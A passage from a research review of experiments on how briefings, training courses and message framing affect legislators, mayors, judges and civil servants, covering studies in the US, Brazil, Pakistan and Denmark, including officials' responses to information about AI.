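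Spillover may also have distorted the comparison, because the control group included every legislator–bill pair without a direct briefing, even if the legislator's office-mate had received one. If briefed legislators influenced their office-mates, this raised support in the control group and made both messengers look less effective. Zelizer's separate analysis of legislators in shared offices estimates the advocate's effect at 0.7 points on those assigned to meet him and 4.4 points on their office-mates. He is unlikely to have persuaded office-mates more than the legislators he was assigned to meet, so the trial was probably too small to measure either effect well.

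The trial also compared only two people. The staffer was Zelizer himself, who had helped design the study and had already briefed many of the same legislators the year before. The advocate was well known in the legislature as a champion of veterans. Legislators may have trusted one role more than the other, as the cheap-talk model would predict, or they may have got on better with one of the men. Researchers would need several staffers and several advocates to separate the two explanations.

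The northern trials had different weaknesses. In 2016 and 2017, every legislator received an email asking for a tweet, and the treatment group also received a fact sheet about one of two budget items. These trials therefore tested the effect of the fact sheet, not of lobbying. Tweets were so rare that the 2016 result rests on three supporters with the fact sheet and six without it. In 2018 the lobbyist did not contact the control group, so the trial was a cleaner test of contact, but nobody in either group tweeted. Legislators who received the fact sheet in both 2016 and 2017 were no more supportive than those who never received it.

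Camp and colleagues consider several reasons for the null results. Legislators may not have read the emails, although some replied and two staffers reported that their legislator had publicised support. Lobbyists might have had more influence at the drafting stage, or in private conversations that never led to a tweet. In 2018, dozens of colleges were lobbying for the same programme, so one more email may have added little. An appeal can backfire if legislators take it as a sign that the lobbyist expects to lose.

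A more general explanation is what statisticians call the "piranha problem". The many proposed influences on legislators, including donors, party leaders, constituents and the press, cannot all have large, independent and consistent effects on the same decision. Most must therefore have little effect most of the time, and Camp and colleagues may have studied some of those cases.

They argue that none of the specific explanations is likely to account for all four null results. One trial, for example, took place in person and on a subject where nobody else was lobbying. But the results may not share a single cause. The emailed fact sheets are good evidence that a page of research sent to a full inbox rarely wins public support. The evidence against a face-to-face briefing by an advocate is much weaker, because it comes from one advocate and 24 legislators, and a benefit of up to 3 points remains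 plausible.

### The setting of a meeting, and who gets one

In a trial reported in *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm in a US state legislature randomly assigned some legislators to "social lobbying", meaning a meeting outside the office. According to Camp and colleagues, the lobbyists met legislative staff to discuss an education budget item, and their legislators' public support for it rose by 12 points. The effect appeared only when the lobbyists took the staffer to dinner, not when they lobbied in the capitol building.

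This result makes it less likely that the northern trials failed simply because they measured support on social media, since Grose and colleagues also measured it there. With about 200 legislators and two budget items, Camp and colleagues could have detected an effect as large as 12 points. Grose and colleagues believe that officials are more receptive in a social setting, but a dinner also gives the lobbyist more time, and a guest may feel obliged to return the favour. Which explanation is right matters to an organisation that wants officials to understand a risk, because if obligation produces the support, a signature obtained over dinner is little evidence of what the official learned.

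A face-to-face briefing can only work if the official agrees to meet. Everyone Zelizer approached in 2015 agreed, but he had the speaker's approval and worked for a caucus of their colleagues. Outsiders find it harder to get meetings. In a trial by Kalla and Broockman (*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, 2016), a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of these members were campaign donors, but the organisation revealed this to only a random subset of the offices.

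When offices did not know that the visitors were donors, only 2.4% made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, according to a press account quoted by Election Law Blog. When offices did know, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often, according to PoliSciData's summary. In a policy brief on the trial, Kalla and Broockman stress that these were ordinary donors, not rich ones whom the offices already knew. For most outside groups, then, a "congressional briefing" will probably mean a meeting with a less senior aide, who has to decide whether to pass the information on. None of Zelizer's trials measured how much of the information given to an aide reaches the legislator.

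### Popular bills and contested risks

Zelizer's briefings worked under unusually favourable conditions. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, and the House had no veterans committee. The legislature had abolished a joint committee on the subject some years earlier, after which the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Zelizer suspects that legislators missed the information the committee had given them, although he can't rule out other causes. His briefings may have worked as well as they did because they supplied information that legislators lacked.

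Officials who face a new technical risk often lack information too, so they may learn more from a first briefing on engineered pathogens or advanced AI than from another one on taxes, where every legislator already has a position. Zelizer expects spillover to be weaker on prominent, contested issues because legislators would be better informed and need a colleague's opinion less. He also doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about Obamacare.

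In other respects, a technical risk is a much harder subject. A sceptical legislator could have checked most of what was in Zelizer's reports, but can't easily check an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which experts may disagree about. Preventing the catastrophe may also impose large costs on an industry that can send its own lobbyists to argue the other side, whereas nobody campaigns against scholarships for student officers. And a legislator risks little by cosponsoring a popular bill, but can lose allies and donors by supporting strict regulation.

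The New Mexico trial suggests that information can influence votes on a disputed subject, since the governor's proposals included a tax cut, but Coppock's later analysis leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Butler and Nickerson told legislators what their own voters wanted, which matters directly to re-election. A briefing that explained the economics of the tax cut might have had much less influence.

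The trials therefore suggest that, on contested risks, a trusted insider who explains a specific, inexpensive measure before the parties have taken sides can probably persuade some additional legislators to support it publicly, mainly those already inclined to agree. The 5-point estimate is not a useful guide to how legislators would respond to an outside advocate who asks for costly action on a disputed danger, because the trials tested nothing close to that.

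Zelizer saw an uncontroversial bill become contested. At one of the caucus meetings, outside the experiment, a first-term Democrat presented a bill to require booster seats for children up to age twelve. A Republican at the meeting agreed to cosponsor it. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and two-thirds of the House voted for it, including most Republicans. While the bill was waiting for the governor's signature, Tea Party activists attacked it as government interference in parenting, and conservative radio and social media spread their criticism. The legislature recalled the bill and killed it, with two-thirds of the House now opposed. The Republican withdrew his cosponsorship, and his party colleagues took their names off the Democrat's other bills.

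## Sessions and courses for mayors, civil servants and judges

Mayors and judges can often act on what they learn without asking anyone, while a legislator can usually only sign a bill or cast one vote among many. This gives researchers a better chance of seeing whether a briefing for mayors or judges changes policy. The main studies of officials outside legislatures cover a 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors, a two-week economics course for American judges, and several months of part-time training for Pakistani civil servants.

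### What Brazilian officials believed before and after seeing a study

Hjort and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association of local governments. One measured officials' beliefs at the association's conferences in 2017 and 2018, where 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, spent half an hour answering questions on a tablet about education programmes for young children. They estimated how much a programme would raise test scores in their own municipality, saw the result of a real trial, and estimated again.

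They answered in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. For comparison, the tablet showed them that an extra year of high school in Brazil raises scores by 0.2. Their first estimates averaged 0.42, or about two years of high school.

Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and had to say how many they would give up to see a study's result. On average they offered about 45, which Hjort and colleagues value at $36, and only 1% offered none. The tablet then drew a number at random, and officials who had offered at least that many tickets gave up that number and saw the result. The number was usually zero, so at least 80% of officials saw a result whatever they had offered, and the findings on beliefs do not come only from the officials most eager to see the results. However, a mayor who would give up lottery tickets to see a study might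 not spend the municipality's budget on one.

On average, officials moved a little over a third of the way from their own estimate to the first result they saw. An official who guessed 0.4 and then learned that a programme had achieved 0.1 would typically settle on about 0.3. Officials gave a second study on the same subject about 30% less weight than the first.

Officials' responses varied widely around these averages. About 28% did not change their estimate, 43% moved part of the way towards the result, 13% overshot it and 15% moved away from it. Some of this is measurement error. The tablet accepted only multiples of 0.1, so an official whose belief rose from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times. Some officials may have been too sure of their first estimate to change it, but then it is odd that nearly all officials would pay for the result. Hjort and colleagues also point out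 that officials might buy a result only to persuade other people, which would be tactical use.

Officials could tell strong evidence from weak, but not very well. They offered 9% more for large studies than for small ones, and large studies changed their estimates more. If sample size were all that mattered, they should have distinguished much more sharply between the two. One of the American studies covered 4,667 children and another, from Michigan, only 123. Suppose an official gives the Michigan result a weight of 20% and their own estimate 80%, a ratio of 1 to 4. The ratio for the larger study should be 38 times as high, giving it a weight of about 90%. The officials' answers correspond to a ratio only 5.4 times as high, or a weight of about 57%. Someone who briefs officials on a weak study and a strong one should therefore expect them to treat the two as more alike than they are.

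Hjort and colleagues found no sign of motivated reasoning. If anything, officials gave slightly less weight to results that confirmed what they already believed. This is weak evidence about how officials respond to information on contested risks, because few politicians have staked their reputations on the effects of preschool programmes. Officials also gave their new estimates within minutes of seeing the result, so the experiment could not show whether the change lasted.

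### Forty-five minutes on tax reminder letters

The other Brazilian experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a session on raising local tax revenue and did not invite another 937. A local instructor spoke for 30 minutes and took questions for 15. She explained what an impact evaluation is, showed a sample letter reminding taxpayers to pay, and went through the results of several trials. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. Mayors left with a printed summary.

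Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the uninvited group, 32% of respondents said that their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Hjort and colleagues report their intention-to-treat estimates in an online appendix, but the attendance figures imply that being invited raised the share by about 3.8 points, with a standard error of 2.0. That is about 34 extra municipalities, or one for every ten mayors who attended.

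Hjort and colleagues later emailed a link to the printed summary to the invited mayors who had not attended. Few clicked on it, but the estimate for attenders may still be slightly off as a result.

A bigger worry is that the result depends on what officials said over the telephone. Mayors who had enjoyed the session might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the effect was almost the same when estimated from the answers of municipal finance officials, who had less reason to please the researchers. The answers were still imprecise, since 37% of mayors in the uninvited group said their municipality used reminders, compared with only 28% of finance officials. Almost a tenth of responses failed an attention check, which asked whether the reminders told taxpayers about a constitutional reform in 1988. Leaving these out lowers the estimate only slightly, to 9.3 points.

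The interviewers also asked how much reminder letters increase revenue. The figure presented at the session was 12%, and uninvited officials' estimates were off by about 7 percentage points on average. Attendance reduced the error by about 1.4 points. This is modest but real evidence that mayors remembered the content more than a year later. Finance officials' estimates improved at least as much, although only mayors had been invited, so the information must have spread within the town hall, perhaps through the printed summary.

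It is less clear why the session worked. Mayors may have learned from it that reminder letters exist. Hjort and colleagues argue that the idea was already fairly well known, since a third of uninvited municipalities used the letters. This is only partly convincing, because the mayors who could still adopt the policy came from the other two-thirds. The session does not seem to have worked just by reminding mayors to act on unpaid taxes, since that should have spread other measures too, and the session had no effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers.

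Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. To test this, they would have needed another group of mayors who heard the recommendation but not the results. An organisation that only wants a policy adopted may not care about the difference, but it matters more to anyone who wants officials to judge risks well, because a mayor who acts on a recommendation alone would follow a bad one just as readily.

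The policy was also easy to adopt. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they are cheap, simple, well tested and uncontroversial, and bring in money that mayors want. They expect that changing officials' beliefs would lead to action less often for policies that are expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive.

### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran an intensive two-week course from 1976 to 1998. Its founder, Henry Manne, was a leading figure in the law-and-economics movement, which uses economic reasoning to judge legal rules. Lecturers such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson taught subjects including property rights, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. The course took place at a beachside hotel, and the organisers paid all expenses and invited judges' families. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later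 became a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun". By the early 1990s almost half of working federal judges had attended, according to *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024).

Scholars of law and economics assess whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. Applied to crime, this approach implies that if the police catch one thief in five, a penalty will deter theft only if it exceeds five times the gain from each theft. A judge who accepts this reasoning may choose a harsher sentence than a judge who thinks mainly about what the offender deserves or how to reform them.

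Judges were not randomly assigned to the course, so Ash and colleagues compared the change in each judge's decisions after attending with the change over the same period among fellow judges who attended in other years. Suppose two judges on the same appeals court take the course, one in 1980 and the other in 1985. The first votes against government agencies in 40% of cases just before 1980 and in 58% just after. Over the same period the second, who has not yet attended, goes from 45% to 48%. The first judge's rate rises by 18 percentage points and the second's by 3, so the estimated effect is 15 points.

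This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two judges, and of any change in law or politics that affected the whole court. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so both judges should hear a similar mix. The method fails if the first judge would have changed more than the second even without the course. First-come, first-served admission makes this less likely. The course was oversubscribed until the late 1980s, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

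Ash and colleagues left out judges who never attended, because those judges' decisions and language were already changing differently from those of attendees. They therefore compared judges who attended earlier with judges who attended later. This method mainly measures short-run effects, because the gap between the two groups should close once both have taken the course.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | How long it lasted |
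|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.5 before 1987 | Clear for three years, then faded |
| Appeals court votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 to 17 points | Similar in short-run and longer-run estimates |
| Conservative appeals court votes in labour and regulation cases | 5 to 30 points, depending on the years included | About five years |
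| Prison sentences in criminal cases | 6 points | Clear for two years, then uncertain |

Ash and colleagues measured language with software that scores how close an opinion's wording is to a list of terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". The effect was larger before 1987, which makes sense because judges later picked up economics in other ways. The judges adopted economic concepts but did not use more statistical vocabulary, and may have used less. This is unusually direct evidence of conceptual use, since it comes from what officials wrote in their ordinary work and not from what they told a researcher.

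The effect on votes is less certain. In their summary, Ash and colleagues report that votes against agencies increased by 16 to 17 percentage points. Elsewhere they give the increase as 15 percent, which would be smaller if they meant 15 percent of the original rate. Their figures for conservative votes come from cases that experts coded by hand, which make up only 5 percent of decisions. The course had no clear effect on votes in cases unrelated to economics.

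The change in sentencing is surprising because the course did not emphasise criminal law. Economics could also have made judges more lenient, since prison is expensive for taxpayers and stops people working. The probability of a prison sentence rose by 8 percentage points for crimes not involving drugs and by about half as much for drug crimes, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Ash and colleagues suggest that lecturers also influenced this difference. Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs, always began with that subject, according to a former director of the programme. Even so, the organisers could hardly have predicted the overall effect on sentences, and teaching officials any general way of thinking carries a similar risk of unexpected effects.

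The main threat to these findings is that some judges may have been changing before they attended. In the three years before the course, future attenders were already becoming more likely to vote against agencies. Judges who were turning against regulation may have been more drawn to an economics course. The earlier trend disappears under several reasonable changes to the analysis, while the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot fully rule this explanation out. They find no such earlier trend in economic language. The results for both language and agency votes also depend on giving each judge equal weight in each year, and neither holds up when judges with more cases are given more weight.

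The effect may not come entirely from the two-week course, either. The organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to other events, and some judges took advanced courses. Republican-appointed judges who attended were more likely than others to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Ash and colleagues' estimate is therefore closer to the effect of entering the programme than to the effect of its lectures alone.

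Ash and colleagues use their lowest estimate for conservative votes to calculate that the programme could explain a tenth of the rise in conservative judging from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. If attendance raises conservative voting by 5 points and 40% of judges attend, the average rises by 2 points, out of a total rise of 20. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) report in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* that an earlier version of the research supported a share of up to 30%. The threefold difference between versions is a good reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

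Many people would dispute that direction. In a 1993 case, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make local companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious". Later courts have cited the ruling more than 200 times. One ruling cannot show how the course affected Jolly's thinking, but it does show the stakes in such cases.

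Ash and colleagues argue that the course persuaded judges because it was not crude propaganda. Respected economists taught accepted methods, and judges appointed by both parties praised it. But George Priest, who often taught there, thought the organisers confined liberal economists to safe topics: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Manne raised money from large corporations by stressing what the programme might mean for antitrust law. An organiser can influence decisions by choosing what to teach, even if every lecture is accurate, just as the prosecutor in the example can by choosing which tests to run.

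The evidence on whether the judges decided cases better is mixed. Ash and colleagues cite Baye and Wright (2011), who found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this training. But later judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more often. Ash and colleagues conclude that how one evaluates the programme depends on one's view of the economic approach to law.

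### Training Pakistani civil servants to judge evidence

A course can also teach officials how to assess evidence, without telling them what to conclude. Mehmood and colleagues tried this with about 200 people, nearly everyone who entered Pakistan's elite civil service in one year. The researchers call them deputy ministers, but they were recruits at a training academy who had recently passed a highly competitive entrance exam.

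In October 2020 each recruit chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, explains how to tell whether one thing causes another. *Mindsight*, a self-help book by Daniel Siegel, served as a placebo. A lottery then decided which book each recruit received. Recruits who chose the econometrics book had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who chose the self-help book had a 15% chance of getting the econometrics book. Mehmood and colleagues accounted for each recruit's original choice, so some recruits' greater interest in statistics could not explain the results.

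Both groups wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and another 1,500 words on how they would apply it at work. In March 2021 they attended separate online workshops, each with presentations, a discussion and a video lecture by one of the book's authors. The work counted towards their final marks, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150. With the placebo book, both groups had the same amount of homework and the same incentives, so a difference between them should come from what they studied.

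The recruits understood what they read. In the academy's own exams, which the researchers did not set, those who had studied econometrics scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. A gain of 0.8 would move an average candidate ahead of almost four-fifths of the class. The research methods exam overlapped with the book, but the recruits took it months later and had a career interest in doing well. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), a trial of an online behavioural economics course for Latin American and Caribbean officials, also tested comprehension. It randomly assigned officials to take a seven-question test either before or after the course, and those who took it afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher.

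Training also changed what recruits wanted to know. They said how much public money they would spend on different kinds of information about deworming, which rids schoolchildren of parasitic worms. The econometrics group offered $5,000 to $8,500 more than the placebo group for the results of a randomised trial. It offered less than the placebo group for a simple comparison of schools with and without a deworming programme, and about the same for a senior official's advice. So the training did not simply make recruits value all evidence more. But the money was hypothetical, and recruits may have offered more than they would really spend.

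The recruits then chose between deworming and computer laboratories for schools in a small town, a decision that similar officials faced at the time. Mehmood and colleagues recommended the computers, so that recruits trying to please the researchers would choose against the evidence that followed. They then showed the recruits a trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. Most had expected about 5%. Among recruits with econometrics training, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The placebo group hardly changed their beliefs. The training affected only the choices of recruits who had expected an effect below 13%, as one would hope if they were responding to the evidence.

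The placebo group ignored the study, which is puzzling because the Brazilian officials had no such training and still moved about a third of the way towards a result. The Brazilians had volunteered during a conference break, whereas the Pakistani recruits were completing compulsory training and had just heard the researchers recommend the other policy. If these differences explain the gap, a course in statistics may add less for officials who already want the information. The exercise also rewarded recruits for trusting one trial. It did not test whether they knew when to doubt a trial, which a good course should also teach.

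The training seems to have affected real budgets too. In conference slides under the same title, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report that about a year later, officials who had studied econometrics were twice as likely as the others to recommend funding for deworming, and recommended amounts three times as large. The training did not affect funding for policies on which the researchers had given them no trial evidence. These recommendations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because making them was part of the officials' duties.

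The researchers did not commit to this test in advance, however. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered their hypotheses in December 2022, more than a year after the training had ended and a month before they presented the results. Registration can keep researchers from choosing the outcomes that look best, but only if they register before seeing the data. This is less of a problem for the exam results because they came from the academy's regular assessments, although the researchers could still choose which assessments to report.

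The same registration describes a follow-up with tax officers that would connect the Pakistani and Brazilian research. Half of the officers study econometrics. Every officer receives a one-page summary of evidence that reminder letters increase tax collection, either from a randomised trial or from a weaker, correlational study. The training is intended to make officers respond more to the trial but not to the correlational study. By January 2023, the researchers had collected data on 230 officers but had not yet analysed the data.

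### Teaching officials about AI and its harms

In 2021 the same three researchers, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, also registered a plan to test training on AI itself. *Training Policymakers in AI* proposed dividing 300 Pakistani officials into three groups. One would learn about the benefits of AI for policymaking, another about its possible harms, and the third would receive no training.

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports results from what is probably the same trial, although it describes the design differently. AI workshops made elite officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to direct more funding to digitisation. The researchers also randomly exposed some officials to what they call AI fairness activism, which reduced both. On an online platform, citizens gave higher ratings to the efforts of officials who had attended the workshops, especially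 in land disputes, and lower ratings to those who had been exposed to the activism.

Of these trials, this one is the closest to a briefing on a technical risk, and it suggests that officials' attitudes to a new technology depend a good deal on whether they hear about its benefits or its risks. But fairness is a different concern from catastrophe, and using less AI in one's own office is a much smaller step than regulating the companies that make it. The lower ratings also show that a warning can do harm. If AI does help officials settle land disputes, a warning that discourages them from using it leaves some citizens worse off, unless it also prevents harms not reflected in the ratings.

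### Length, authority and the cost of acting

The three main studies differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Brazilian mayors | US federal judges | Pakistani recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 45 minutes | Two weeks, with later events for some | About four months, part-time |
| Power to act alone | High, since mayors control how the budget is spent | Full for a trial judge's sentence, shared among three judges on appeal | Low, since they recommend spending to the finance ministry |
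| Cost of the act to the official | Small, and it may raise revenue | Almost none, because federal judges have life tenure | None in the exercise, some in a real budget request |
| Main result | Adoption up 10 points among attenders | Votes against agencies up 16 to 17 points | Share choosing deworming up from 40% to 80% |
| Quality of the comparison | Random invitations | Year of attendance, partly a matter of luck | Random choice of book |

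The effects are larger for the longer courses, but that does not show that length caused the difference. The best evidence on length within a single study comes from Pakistan. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, before the workshop, recruits who had read the econometrics book and written the essays rated the importance of quantitative analysis about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale than the placebo group, whose average was 2.7. After the workshop, the gap was 1.5 points. The workshop seems to have helped, but the researchers asked the question again as soon as it ended, when enthusiasm would have been highest.

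A short session can evidently be enough when there is one specific thing to do. In Brazil, ten mayors had to attend a 45-minute session for each extra municipality that acted, which took about seven and a half hours of their time in total. A 45-minute talk seems very unlikely to change how judges write their opinions. But a two-week general course has less predictable results, as the change in criminal sentences showed, and most officials could not spare the time.

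Officials with more authority can act on their beliefs in fewer steps. A Brazilian mayor who liked the idea of reminder letters could tell the finance department to send them. An appeals judge needs at least one of two colleagues to agree, so changing one judge's vote often won't change the outcome. In Pakistan, the finance ministry could turn down a request for deworming money. A legislator who wants to reduce a technical risk faces even more steps, so a briefing that worked as well as the Brazilian one might produce no visible change in the law.

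None of the officials in these studies had to give up much to act on what they had learned. The mayors stood to gain revenue, and voters could not remove the judges. Courses probably help less when a decision would hurt an official politically. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) surveyed 3,521 local politicians and gave a randomly chosen group a course on using evidence. The course improved the politicians' statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it.

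## Experiments on framing, source and prior belief

An organisation that briefs officials chooses the subject line, the evidence, the name at the bottom and whether a risk appears in words or as a percentage, though it can rarely change how much authority the officials have or what their party wants. Researchers have tested these choices in two ways. In field experiments, they email different versions of a message to thousands of officials and record who opens it or clicks on a link. In survey experiments, they ask officials to interpret information and vary how they present it. Field experiments measure what officials do at work but reveal little about what they believe. Survey experiments measure belief more directly, but officials risk nothing by answering carelessly.

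### Stories and expert information about AI

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some legislators received a story, for example about competition with China or Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI.

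Legislators who received a story were about 30% more likely to engage than the control group. Engaging meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending the webinar. Expert information increased engagement by about as much. Legislators were as interested in AI's social and ethical effects as in its economic and geopolitical ones, regardless of party.

In their summary of the trial, Schiff and Schiff give only the relative increase, which could describe a large effect or a tiny one. If 10% of the control group engaged, a 30% increase would mean 3 more legislators engaging out of every 100. If only 1% did, it would mean 3 more out of every 1,000. Some of the increase may also come from the links themselves, since a story or a fact sheet is more tempting to click on than an organisation's home page.

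Schiff and Schiff's trial measured clicks and registrations, which show attention, so it does not establish their claim that stories are "just as persuasive as expert information". A legislator can click on a story about a wrongful arrest without changing their opinion of facial recognition. The trial is better evidence of who engages with an email. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Mass emails therefore do the least to help legislatures with the fewest other sources of advice.

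### Economic evidence and local data

Purtle, Nelson and colleagues ran a similar trial and reported the underlying rates in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022). In spring 2021 they sent state legislators two emails about child abuse, neglect and other childhood experiences that raise the risk of mental illness and addiction later in life. One version gave figures for the legislator's own state and estimated what child maltreatment costs its public services. Another gave the state figures without the costs, and a third gave only national figures. Each email linked to a one-page policy brief and offered a consultation with the lead researcher.

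| Share of legislators who | State figures and costs | State figures only | National figures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the first email | 22.8% | 14.9% | 18.5% |
| Opened the second email | 20.9% | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| Clicked on the brief in the first email | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Asked for a consultation after the first email | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Legislators decide whether to open an email before they see its contents, so any effect on opening must come from the subject line. The subject line of the version with costs mentioned "economic impact", which seemed to attract only Democrats. They opened 28.4% of the first emails with costs and 19.3% of those with national figures, while Republicans opened 17.4% and 17.8% respectively. State figures without costs deterred Republicans, who opened only 11.3% of those emails. In an earlier survey, Republican legislators had been especially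 likely to call economic evidence and local data important, so asking officials what they want to read may be a poor way to design a briefing.

These differences are less certain than they look. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators in the same state would not compare different emails. The trial therefore compared 50 states, not 6,509 independent legislators, and legislators from the same state tended to behave alike. After adjusting for that similarity, they estimated that the odds of opening the first email were 21% higher for the version with costs than for the version with national figures, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 166% higher. The difference between the parties comes from an analysis that did not make this adjustment.

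The low rates further down the table are more reliable. Of every 1,000 legislators who received the first email, about 187 opened it, 32 clicked on the brief and 2 or 3 asked for a consultation. The subject line that got more people to open the email did not get more clicks. Purtle and colleagues sensibly advise putting the main finding in the body of the email, since most people who open it will read nothing else.

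### Who endorses the policy

An endorsement can also catch an official's attention. For *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, Pereira (2021) worked with Welcoming America, a group that encourages local governments to include immigrants. In 2018 the group emailed 18,741 local elected officials about a new certification programme that Salt Lake County had joined with bipartisan support. Every email carried the same quotation from an article signed by a Republican and a Democrat. Pereira randomly varied whether the email attributed the quotation to the Republican, the Democrat or both, all of which were truthful.

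Officials were 4.1 percentage points less likely to click on a link when the endorsement came from the other party instead of their own. Overall, 38.3% clicked on at least one link. That is far more than in Purtle and colleagues' trial, so the difference between the versions is more reliable than the overall rate.

The joint endorsement did no better than one from the other party alone. This is surprising because an official might reasonably see agreement between opponents as a sign that a policy is sound. In the cheap-talk model, an official can also learn more from two advisers with different biases than from one. Pereira suggests that officials favour their own side and distrust colleagues who work with the other one. If officials were only using party labels to guess how moderate a policy was, the joint endorsement should have attracted more interest than the other party's, particularly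 in closely fought districts, but it did not.

But an official may trust a bipartisan policy more and still find it less urgent to read about. Immigration was also a bitterly partisan subject in 2018. Pereira expects party labels to matter more on less prominent issues, where officials know less about the policy itself. If so, they would be a bigger problem for anyone explaining an unfamiliar risk, but this can't be tested with the trial's data because it covered only one subject.

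*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* reports surveys of US municipal officials that suggest one way round the problem. Officials whose ideology disposed them against a policy were less willing to learn about other cities' experience with it. They were more willing when the description emphasised that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. People sometimes exaggerate their party loyalty in surveys, but that may not explain the effect of party, since Pereira's officials responded to party labels even when they had no reason to think voters could see what they clicked on.

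### How Danish councillors read a table

Officials' prior beliefs can affect what they take from the evidence they read. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a survey of 954 Danish city councillors. Danish councils regularly decide whether to run a service themselves or pay a private company to do it, and the parties disagree about this. The researchers first asked councillors for their general views on the question. Later in the survey, some councillors saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to choose the better performer. They had to calculate the last column below themselves.

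| School | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 107 | 32 | 107 ÷ 139 = 77% |
| Private | 47 | 9 | 47 ÷ 56 = 84% |

The private school satisfies a larger share of its parents, but the public school looks better at first glance because it has far more parents in total and more than twice as many satisfied ones. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so the public school did better. A placebo group saw the labels "School A" and "School B", which gave them no reason to prefer either.

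In the placebo groups for this test and a similar one on road maintenance, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When the options were labelled "public" and "private", answers depended heavily on politics. According to Aarhus BSS's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, the university's own account of the research, 97% of councillors who strongly favoured private services correctly chose the private school when it did better, while 44% of those who strongly favoured public services wrongly chose the public school. Across the versions of both tests, councillors with the strongest views were right 84–98% of the time when the figures supported those views and 38–61% when they did not. Ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias.

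Baekgaard and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning. It likely happens because people check the figures less carefully when their first impression suits them. A supporter of public schools sees 107 satisfied parents and stops there, while a supporter of private schools looks for a reason that 107 might be the wrong number to compare.

Bayesian updating could also explain part of the result. The gap between the schools is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. A councillor with good reasons to think public schools are better could sensibly still think so after seeing the table. The researchers reply that they asked for a judgement based only on the figures, but some councillors may have answered the broader question anyway.

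A third test counts against this explanation. Councillors saw success rates at a public and a private rehabilitation centre for one, three or five kinds of injury, and the same centre did better on every injury they saw. A Bayesian should find five consistent results more convincing than one, so the gap between councillors with opposite views should have narrowed. Instead, it widened from 28 to 50 percentage points when the private centre did better. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the result and became better at reading it. Those who disliked it did about as badly with five results as with one. The gap also grew when the public centre did better, but that increase could have been due to chance. Even so, the test gives no reason to expect that a longer briefing will persuade officials whom a short one did not.

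### Asking politicians to justify their answers

If the problem is careless reading, making officials explain their judgements might help. Psychologists have found that people often think more carefully when they expect to justify a judgement. Another Danish experiment tested this with 889 city councillors and 2,109 members of the public, using a similar table on care for the elderly. Some participants had to write an argument they could use with someone who thought the other provider was better.

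| Group | Correct when the figures most opposed their views | Correct when the figures most suited their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

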